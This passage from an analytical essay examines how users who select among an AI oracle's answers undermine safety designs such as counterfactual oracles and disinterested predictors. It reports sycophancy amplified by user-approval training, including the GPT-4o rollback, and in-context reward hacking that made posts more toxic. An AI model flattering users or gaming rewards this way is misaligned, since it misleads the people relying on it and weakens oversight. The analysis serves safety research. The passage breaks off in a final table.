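Their main correction treats the winner's estimate as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off, because the winner's must be the higher of the two. The corrected estimate is the true value at which half of such winning estimates would be higher than the observed one. Suppose the winner scores 3, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance error). If the runner-up scored 0, the corrected estimate is still 3.0. If the runner-up scored 2.5, it drops to 1.9. If the runner-up scored 2.9, it drops to −3.8, because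 so narrow a win is what one would expect from an option that only just cleared the cut-off.

These corrections are so extreme because the guarantee must hold for each possible winner separately. For most purposes, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method that keeps the estimate within a plausible range and guarantees accuracy on average over all the options that might have won. They compared the methods on data about American neighbourhoods, selecting those where children from poor families later earned most. The table shows the estimated advantage of the selected neighbourhoods, in percentiles of adult income.

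| Method | Average advantage | Average width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Separate guarantee for each winner | 8.19 | 21.46 |

For San Jose, the correction changed the estimate by at most $3, because no other site's estimate was close to San Jose's. The winner's curse therefore can't explain the disappointing follow-up, and the new sites probably lacked something that San Jose had, such as its connections with local employers.

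A simpler remedy is to choose the winner with half the data and estimate its effect with the other half. This removes the bias, but in the simulations the selected site's true effect was $514 lower on average, a drop of over a quarter. Combining each estimate with a prior, as Smith and Winkler suggested, works only as well as the prior. When Andrews and colleagues estimated a normally distributed prior from the neighbourhood data, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area.

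Newer methods suit oracles better in some respects. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a method that allows any correlation between the candidates, so it could handle models that share errors. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the top-ranked models on leaderboards among its applications.

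Users also need to know which error they want to correct. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that "winner's curse" can refer to different goals. Suppose the chosen option looks worth 10 but is worth 6, while the best option is worth 8. A council that will choose once needs to know that the winner is overrated by 4. Someone who expects to keep experimenting may care more about the value of the best option, or about the 2 units lost by missing it.

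All these corrections require data on the results that were not selected. A developer who tests ten versions of a chatbot in private and publishes only the best score withholds the other nine, including the runner-up's.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

If the user won't disclose the other analyses, someone else can try to reconstruct them. Miao and colleagues, who had AI agents with opposing views analyse the same data, propose the m-value for this purpose. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data. An m-value holds the data fixed and imagines other defensible analyses. Let Π be a distribution over such analyses, T the result of one drawn at random from Π, and t₀ the reported result. Then

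m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }.

If 2% of analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. When the reported analysis is a random draw from Π, the m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such reports have an m-value below 0.05.

The Agentic Bootstrap method estimates Π from the models that AI agents try. For the immigration question, it used the 4,392 models that passed review. This reference set cost about $100, and anyone can use it to judge every report on the same question.

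They then compared the agents' distribution with 897 analyses by the 42 human teams that had studied the question. Of the human analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of that distribution. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human ones did, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people analyse data differently from agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that no agent had tried.

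An m-value depends heavily on Π. Suppose analysts can measure immigration in two ways, and a result as high as the reported one appears in 1% of analyses with the first measure and 9% with the second. If the reference set uses each measure half the time, m is 10%. If it uses the first measure 90% of the time, m falls to 3.6% and the same report looks suspicious. The agents, personas and prompts all affect this mix, so whoever builds the reference set could choose them to get the m-value they want.

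Miao and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the set with another company's agent. The two sets agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human reports. This is reassuring about the overall pattern, but less so about individual reports. Only about one report in seven was flagged, so if both sets flag the same share, a 7% disagreement means that roughly a quarter of the reports flagged with one set would not be flagged with the other.

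A small m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong, since the best analysis may be one that few analysts think of. A result with an ordinary m-value may still have been selected. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and anything beyond about ±2 counts as significant, so a user could choose a significant result in either direction without triggering a warning. When the defensible analyses disagree this much, their spread is more useful to a council than the m-value of any one report.

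### Correcting a model's labels

Another approach is to make each configuration more accurate, so that a user has fewer errors to choose from. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions from text that language models had labelled. The methods differed in which texts people labelled, whether the researcher used the human labels alone or together with the model's, and how the researcher picked the model. Some applied a statistical correction, which estimates the model's errors from the texts that both people and the model had labelled and adjusts the final result.

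Mixing human labels into a large set of model labels did little to lower false-positive rates, which stayed between 30% and 38%. A random sample of 100 human labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. Confidence-Driven Inference, one of the statistical corrections, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, such corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the labels without correction.

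Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the best result on average, but the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for the models. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample reduced the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. How researchers picked the texts for people to label hardly mattered.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on which mistake is worse. They recommend human labels alone or a corrected estimate for claims of a new discovery, and an uncorrected mixture where missing a real effect would do more harm. The hospital is an example of the second case if the labels come from patient records and the question is whether closures led to more complications, because a correction that makes false alarms rare could also hide most of the harm.

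These tests measured accidental errors, not how often a shopper would succeed by trying many corrected configurations and reporting one. If each configuration had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, trying 20 would give a 64% chance of at least one, the same chance the official started with. The real figure would probably be lower, because the corrections would all use the same human labels and so wouldn't be independent.

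### Getting a complete record

Bonferroni needs the number of tests, Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values, the betting method needs every answer in order, and inference on winners needs the losing estimates. A council can try to get this information in several ways, but a determined user can get around each one.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How a user can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the oracle logs all queries and confirms the list to the council | Hiding queries made from a known account | Opening a second account, using another company's model, or running a model privately |
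| The user has to report every answer | Forgetting or quietly dropping unwelcome answers | Leaving out whole conversations, which nobody else knows about |
| The oracle combines many samples and wordings into one answer | Resampling, and most small changes of wording | Taking the question to other models until a combined answer suits |

A company's log is the strongest evidence of the three, since the user can't edit it. But somebody has to decide which queries count as attempts at the same question. The official may have asked about ambulance times, hospital budgets and a neighbouring town, and each could be background research or another attempt. A log also reveals private conversations, though a company could limit this by confirming only the number of queries.

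Requiring users to report every answer works best on people who are already honest. It may still change their behavior, because a sincere user who asks again only when they dislike the answer would have to report both answers.

Combining a model's repeated answers does not remove its consistent errors. Suppose each of five models consistently calls a tenth of unsafe hospitals safe, and their errors are independent. For any unsafe hospital, an official gains nothing by asking the same model again, but trying all five gives a 41% chance that at least one model's combined answer is "safe". The true chance is probably lower because real models share many of their errors. Combining answers across models would prevent the official from picking a favourable model only if the official couldn't also consult the models one at a time.

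The more reliable substitutes work without tracking the user, but each requires the council, or someone it trusts, to control the questions, the data or the comparison. A council clerk can put a preregistered set of questions to the oracle, which produces a complete record. A reusable holdout counts every question about the data it protects, whoever asks it. A reference set of analyses shows the council what the user could have found.

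### A question that comes up only once

Most of these methods compare a result with a null distribution, which is the range of results expected if there were nothing to find. The question "Is it safe to close this hospital?" has no null distribution, because nobody can repeat the closure to see how often it ends badly. The 10% error rate in the example was an assumption, and without it the bets on the oracle's answers would have no fair price.

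The council could estimate the rate by asking the oracle about past closures that turned out to be unsafe. If it wrongly answers "safe" about four of forty, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. If the true rate is 24% and the council sets the bets assuming 10%, an official who keeps asking about an unsafe hospital has a 10% chance of reaching $81, not 1.2%. Past cases can also make the oracle look more accurate than it would be on a proposed closure, because it may have read what happened after the past ones.

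A Bayesian council could skip the null distribution and update its own probability that closure is safe. It would need a prior and a model of how the official searched. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* cautions that Bayesian probabilities are always consistent with their prior, but they keep false alarms rare under selective reporting only if the prior and the model are sound.

The council can use the idea behind the m-value without an error rate. It could write 100 reasonable versions of the question, put them all to the oracle and count how often the official's answer comes up. If 12 versions produce "safe", the official's answer is unusual for this oracle. The 12% is not the probability that closure is safe, since an oracle that is wrong about the local roads may be wrong in all 100 versions. But "12 of 100 versions" describes the oracle's output more accurately than a single "safe",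 and the council can look for what those 12 versions have in common.

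## When the kept answers train the next oracle

In the examples so far, the oracle stays the same while users choose among its answers. But developers also train new models on the answers of old ones, and users help decide which answers are used. Someone who shares an answer, posts it online or gives it a thumbs-up may be adding it to the next model's training data. The next model then produces more of what users keep, although the old model did not answer with that aim. This can happen even if the designers trained the old model to be indifferent to the effects of its answers.

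### Retraining on what users keep

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like best. A public dataset called JourneyDB collected these enlarged pictures, so people who were only choosing a picture were also choosing training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model what happens when developers repeat this process. Each round has three steps:

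1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A user keeps one of them, choosing each with a probability proportional to exp(r), where the reward r measures how much users like that output.
3. The developer trains the next model to reproduce the kept outputs.

They prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the change is fastest when the outputs differ most in how much users like them. In the long run only the best-liked outputs remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model. If K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving away from its starting point. The equivalent penalty has strength 1/t, so it weakens with every round.

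Suppose everyone who asks whether an unsafe hospital is safe sees two answers and keeps one. When the answers differ, users keep "safe" three times out of four. At first, both answers are "safe" 1% of the time and they differ 18% of the time, so "safe" makes up 1% + 0.75 × 18% = 14.5% of the kept answers. If the next model reproduces this share exactly, it answers "safe" 14.5% of the time, up from 10% for the first model. The table continues the calculation and compares it with two variations.

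| Round of retraining | Users keep "safe" three times in four | Users always keep "safe" if they see it | Three times in four, with half the training data from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 | 21% | 34% | 14% |
| 3 | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| 5 | 51% | 97% | 16% |
| 10 | 95% | over 99.9% | 17% |

In the third column, each round has the same effect as doubling the number of queries. After five rounds, the chance that one query returns "safe" equals the chance of getting at least one "safe" from 32 queries to the original oracle.

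This change also affects people who don't select. In the second column, a council that honestly asks ten times and requires six "safe" replies is wrong about 40% of the time after five rounds, up from less than 0.1% at the start. A complete log of its queries would show nothing unusual. Waiting for the next model, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, could also backfire if that model was trained on the answers users kept.

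One official's choices would have little effect among those of millions of users, so the process depends on a preference that many people share, such as wanting to hear that their plan will work. A weaker preference would also slow the process. If users kept "safe" only 55% of the time when the answers differed, ten rounds would raise its share to 23% instead of 95%.

### Mixing in real data

The last column of the table levels off because half the training data comes from outside the loop. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for mixtures of real and kept data. If users choose among four outputs, as on Midjourney, the limit applies when kept outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data. The average reward still ends up higher than it started.

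They tested this on small pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a program that simulated users kept 2,500. When the reward was higher for pictures that looked like airplanes, the model produced almost only airplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward depended only on how confidently a classifier recognised a picture, whatever it showed. The classes still became unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Users who select only for confidence could likewise favour one verdict on hospitals without meaning to. When two thirds of the data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal.

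Real data keeps the model close to what that data contains, including its errors. In the hospital example, the original model's error rate was already 10%, and it settles at 17% with retraining on a half-and-half mixture.

### When preferences change or conflict

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' preferences stay fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift towards what the model produces. Without real data, an output with a large enough early advantage takes over. In their image experiments, when simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats pushed the model towards cats. With 90% real data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

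Users may also disagree with one another. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that two groups with sharply different preferences can produce a stable mixture, in which each group's favourite answers appear roughly in proportion to how many of the choices that group makes. Opponents of hospital closures could therefore keep "unsafe" answers in circulation. But the proof assumes that users choose among many candidates. If they chose between only two answers per question, as in the hospital example, and both groups were equally determined, the larger group's favourites would eventually replace the smaller group's entirely.

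Two other extensions are less reassuring. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that when models train on each other's outputs, using more human-selected data for one model can leave it further from its own users' preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data does not protect a model from people who select outputs maliciously.

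### Whether language models amplify their own habits

The proofs assume that each new model reproduces its training data exactly, which real training does not achieve. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous ones' outputs. The traits mostly stayed constant or faded. When the outputs were documents, the traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. In one case with chat replies, adding two examples to the initial 24 made the trait fade instead of growing stronger.

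These results fit the theory better than they first appear to, because nobody selected among the outputs. In the hospital example, users with no preference would keep "safe" half the time when the answers differed, so the share of "safe" answers would stay at 10%.

Traits were reliably amplified when Roe and colleagues added a preference by training models on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred reply always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, as if users consistently liked the newer style. Traits often grew to an extreme when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original. Some amplified models also wrote short, repetitive text or strings of emojis, which users would notice, but an oracle can say "safe" too often without showing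 these signs.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when preference training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Under weak training, agreement increases if agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than corrections. The change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the original chance of agreement. Given the same difference in reward, a model that agrees 1% of the time therefore shifts about a ninth as much as one that agrees 10% of the time. In their experiments, such reward differences were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

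### User ratings in deployed chatbots

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

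User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and launched it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Because user approval was part of both the training and the trial, the trial was poorly suited to finding answers that were pleasing but bad.

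The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a program to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only how much weight they gave the prediction. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

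The version that gave the prediction a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored it, and the version that gave it a high weight received 28% more. Their tone became more positive and bubbly, and too much training on the prediction produced endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although the training rewarded both. The prediction program also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom send hearts to a chatbot that turns them down. Similarly, an official who hopes to close a hospital probably won't send a heart for an answer that closing it is unsafe.

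Like OpenAI, Meta could use approval to choose among models as well as train them. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted reactions correlated at 0.95 with the change in actual reactions. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the prediction, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release.

### Whether people prefer answers that agree with them

Users' heart and thumb ratings depend on many things besides whether an answer agrees with them, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how users respond to agreement in two preregistered experiments, and the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third.

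In two of the three experiments, people imagined a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community. One of these also varied whether people believed the reply came from a human or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

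| Experiment | People | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated approving replies higher even when the community thought the approval was undeserved. Those replies also made them more convinced that they had been right, so someone who gets one may be less likely to look for a second opinion.

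The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so nobody had to choose between the two. The questions were also about personal conduct, where people have more reason to want approval than on most factual questions. An official who has publicly backed a closure may have a similar reason to want approval.

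### Feedback loops without retraining

A system can also adapt to its users during deployment without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose earlier outputs and their effects become part of the next input. In one example, a model that writes posts to attract attention receives its previous posts as input and makes the next ones more controversial. The posts attract more attention but also become more toxic.

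The official could create such a loop by pasting each reply back into the model along with the council's objections and asking for a more persuasive version. Each request gives the model more information about what convinces this council, even if neither the model nor the official intends to deceive anyone. Testing the model on isolated questions would miss this loop.

Selection can have a similar effect before the user sees any reply. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection by a reward model increases agreement whenever agreeing replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. This requires no retraining, but the effect doesn't compound unless the chosen reply influences later ones, which could happen through a chatbot's memory of past conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so generally.

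### Weakening the loop

No published study appears to have followed the whole loop through several rounds in a deployed chatbot. Meta's experiment and OpenAI's account each cover one round, and neither measured whether the model gave more false answers to factual questions. The evidence that a preference compounds until one kind of answer dominates comes from proofs and from experiments with image generators and fairly small language models.

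An imperfect check on truth can stop the compounding. Suppose users keep "safe" three times in four, but the developer finds and removes half of the false "safe" answers before training. The share of "safe" then falls from 10% to 8%, 6% and 5% over three rounds. The false answer also gradually disappears if at least a third of the training data consists of verified cases of unsafe hospitals labelled "unsafe". If only a tenth does, the false answer's share rises to 78%.

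The check has to be independent of both the users and the oracle, so another AI model with the same errors may not qualify. The check may also come late, because the effects of closing a hospital can take years to appear. If the hospital stays open, no one can observe what closing it would have done.

Real data does more good if the developer chooses it to replace what users discard. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four classes of picture above 8% of the output. All four fell below that level when an even mix of real pictures made up half the training data. All four stayed above it when the mix was weighted towards the classes at risk, although real pictures then made up only a third of the data.

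Another option is to penalise agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing. But there is no agreement to penalise when users ask neutral questions about hospitals and then keep the "safe" answers.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. To catch the drift in answers to neutral questions, a developer would also need to test each new model on questions with known answers, such as whether past closures turned out to be safe, and compare its errors with the previous model's.

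## Which safety claims for oracles survive a user who selects

Most safety claims for oracles are about the oracle's motives. These claims remain true when a user selects among answers, because selection happens after the oracle has answered and does not change its motives. But they do not show that the answers people act on will be unbiased, because the user can introduce bias by choosing which answers to keep.

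### Only answering

The official's oracle only answers questions, as in *Thinking inside the box*, yet the chance of closure in the earlier example ranged from 20.5% to 70%, depending on who asked and how many times. Restricting a system to answering questions prevents it from affecting the outside world except through its answers, and those are what the user selects from.

The best reply is that restricting an oracle to answering questions leaves a person to decide whether to act on the answers. If an official closes a hospital on bad advice, voters can remove the official, and a court can ask how the official got the advice. This protection works only while someone reads the answers before acting on them.

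### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle so that it gains nothing by influencing its readers. Each answer has a small random chance, say 1%, of being erased before anyone sees it. If it is erased, an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Manipulating readers therefore earns the oracle nothing, because its reward is already fixed at zero when they read the answer.

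Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I an indicator that equals 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². If erasures happen with probability ε, the expected reward is then

−ε × [Var(F | erased) + (E[F | erased] − o)²].

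The oracle controls only o. Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o affects neither the average nor the variance of F in that case. The reward is therefore highest when o = E[F | erased], the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, their reaction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the right answer under this reward is 6, and the company makes 7.8 once people have read it. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead answer 10.5, because publishing that figure makes it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

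The design comes with a rule against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the user does ask again, people will probably read the second answer and react to it, so the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without an oracle's influence. The company example shows how much this matters at a 1% erasure rate:

| What the user does after an erasure | Answer that earns the first oracle most |
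|---|---|
| Never asks again | 6 |
| Asks once more | 7.78 |
| Keeps asking until an answer gets through | 10.5 |

In the last row, every oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 60% of the answer people eventually read. If all the oracles give the same answer, that answer must be 10.5. A persistent user turns the counterfactual oracle back into the self-fulfilling kind it was meant to replace, even though no oracle has a goal beyond its score.

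In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect that the people running an oracle will probably re-ask questions whose answers were erased, perhaps in other words, because they will want an answer to every question. A ban on exact repeats is easy to enforce, but to ban rewordings as well, somebody has to judge which questions are the same.

A reader suggested to Armstrong that the oracle could instead assume that people will ignore its current answer and all its future ones, so nobody would need to stop users from asking again. Armstrong replied that an oracle asked n times would base all its answers on a world in which all n were erased, and that such a world is improbable and probably contains a very frustrated user. At a 1% erasure rate, three erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance. A frustrated official might close the hospital without advice, and the oracle's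 answers would then describe the results of that closure.

The rule covers only erased answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow further questions as soon as the previous run has ended, so an official who has read an unwelcome answer may run the oracle again. But the new answer describes a world in which people have read the first one. If people always react to the latest figure, a second run in the company example would give 7.8 and a third 8.9. Someone who repeated the question as a check would get three different numbers, even though all three were correct.

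Consulting several counterfactual oracles causes a similar problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. The only stable pairs of predictions are self-fulfilling. Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a simpler system with fixed answers has replaced it, which would remove the tendency towards self-fulfilling predictions while keeping that world close to the real one.

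A more basic difficulty with the hospital question is that the automatic system has to be able to score an erased answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, the council would have to promise to close the hospital in 1% of cases without seeing the oracle's answer. It could more easily ask how many people in the district will die next year, but after an erasure the number of deaths would depend on what the council decides without the oracle's advice.

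Where answers can be scored, the guarantee holds, but the official can still select. The official can ask separately about deaths within 30 days, ambulance times and patient satisfaction, get an honest answer to each, and show the council only the most convenient one. The design offers a partial remedy, because one erasure event can cover a whole batch of questions, with the oracle rewarded for the sum of the scores. If the council writes the batch and receives the answers directly, it gets either all of them or none, and the official can't use one answer to decide what to ask next.

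### The low-bandwidth oracle

The designers of a low-bandwidth oracle keep its list of permitted answers short enough that no single answer could plausibly bring about the oracle's release. This is easy to believe when the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no". But k answers from a list of L options allow L^k combinations, so twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million. A limit that the designers proved safe for one answer therefore does not cover the series of answers a user gets by asking repeatedly.

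Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a list of safe answers can still contain pairs that are unsafe together. They recommend splitting a large question into parts and having people verify each answer before asking the next. An official looking for an answer they like asks again within seconds, but verifying an answer about a hospital closure might take years.

The official reads the whole series of answers, but the council reads only the one the official passes on, so the original limit still holds for the council. A short list of allowed answers also keeps the official from getting a persuasive two-page argument. But the list can't prevent the official from choosing the wrong verdict, since any list of answers to the hospital question has to include "safe".

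### The disinterested predictor

LawZero's researchers try to keep the motive from forming at all. Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its target is the probability that follows from those data by Bayes' theorem. Developers may not choose between two saved versions of the model by checking which one did better after release. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own published forecasts, but training never rewards it for bringing those effects about.

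The formal version uses symmetry. If a swap of future outcomes leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. It therefore can't favour one of two futures that are equally likely beforehand.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each turn. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is correct once published. A predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number to 5 by forecasting a high chance of "up" when the number is below 5 and a low chance when it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because up and down are mirror images. Whatever probability it gives "up" when the number is 3, it must give "down" when the number is −3. The symmetry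 still allows steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

A user can steer the number by choosing which forecast to publish, which this predictor cannot do. Suppose different wordings of the question produce forecasts between 40% and 60%, and a user who wants the number to rise always publishes 60%. The number then rises by 0.2 per turn on average, or 20 over a hundred turns, and every published forecast is correct.

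The designers would settle the choice before anyone sees the options. They require the program around the predictor to make any selection by explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that commits least about the future. In the example that would be 50%, and the user would have nothing left to select from. This works when the program can identify that it is making a choice, but here it would have to recognise rewordings of the same question.

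### Why coordinated deception is improbable, and how a user can supply the coordination

Even with the right target, a dangerous predictor could emerge by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely. They add a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to misestimate the danger repeatedly, each time in the direction that lets a harmful plan continue.

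Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of comparable predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale.

The theorem doesn't assume independence. It bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The other is the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but no one can compute either directly.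 Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute the claim that the share is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The argument depends on errors being uncoordinated, and a user who selects can coordinate them. Suppose the council will close the hospital only if the official brings favourable answers to ten questions about matters such as staffing and ambulance times. The truth is unfavourable on all ten, and the predictor errs in the official's favour on 1% of wordings, independently. If the official asks each question once, the chance of ten favourable answers is 10^−20. If the official rewords each question until a favourable answer appears, it takes about 100 queries per question, or 1,000 in all. The predictor has no plan in either case. Selection works because the official can keep each favourable answer and move on to the next question, so the ten errors don't have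 to occur together.

Errors that the wordings share would make this easier if they favour the official and harder if they don't. The theorem still holds, because it is about what training produces, not how people use it.

The guardrail could respond to such a search if the surrounding program gave the predictor a history of past queries, since the predictor keeps no memory of them itself. A history of 100 similar questions about staffing is informative. Each answer may still look harmless on its own. If an answer raises the log-odds of a wrongful closure by 0.05, it moves a 10% chance to 10.5%, and 44 such answers move it to 50% if their effects add up. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could combine in this way, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among them. As with query logs, a user could get around a per-account budget by opening a second account.

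### Whether the exclusions cover selection

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the safety case, lists what the argument does not cover: deliberate human misuse, one-off honest mistakes, and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The paper also leaves out adversarial queries and deployments where several predictors interact.

An official who hunts for a false "safe" is plainly misusing the predictor. A sincere user who rechecks only bad news is harder to classify. "Misuse" doesn't fit, because the user intends no harm. The exclusion for isolated mistakes doesn't clearly fit either, because the user's habit produces a series of honest mistakes that all err in the same direction. A well-meaning user who asks only "Is closure safe if ambulance times hold steady?" may get a correct answer and still mislead a council that overlooks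 the condition.

The exclusion for agents comes closest to covering all three, because a person who asks, compares the answers and acts on the one they prefer does by hand what an agent built on the predictor would do. The requirement for explicit, audited criteria applies to the program around the predictor, so the user's own criteria go unaudited. The guarantee therefore never covers selection, though no exclusion explicitly rules it out for well-meaning users.

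In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a separately trained agent could search for questions the predictor gets wrong, a weakness that resembles prompt shopping. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless, because neural networks always make some mistakes.

He proposes two defences. The predictor can estimate its own error and reject questions on which the error is too large, and developers can train the agent together with the predictor so that the agent doesn't exploit the predictor's weaknesses. Nobody can train the official this way, so only the first defence applies to a human user. It should remove many of the errors that a user who selects answers would find. But some error estimates will be too low, and because of the winner's curse, a user who keeps the most favourable of many answers will tend to keep those whose error was underestimated.

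Fornasiere and colleagues hope that two restrictions might be enough to make a public version safe. Users could ask only about facts, not about what somebody would say, and could not ask how agents behave, for example how an expert chemist would make a drug. A second copy of the system would filter out harmful requests. The question "Is it safe to close this hospital?" and each rewording of it pass both restrictions.

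The design does protect against selection over the longer term, because it labels most training text as something that somebody said. If a user kept a "safe" answer and posted it, the answer would enter the next predictor's training data as a claim, not as a fact.

### When asking again is a check

The last claim is that a person decides what to do with an answer and can check it by asking again. It comes with no theorem. Whether it holds depends on the rule the person follows, as a comparison of three rules shows for an oracle that is right 90% of the time with independent errors:

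| Rule | Unsafe hospital wrongly cleared | Safe hospital wrongly condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 10% | 10% |
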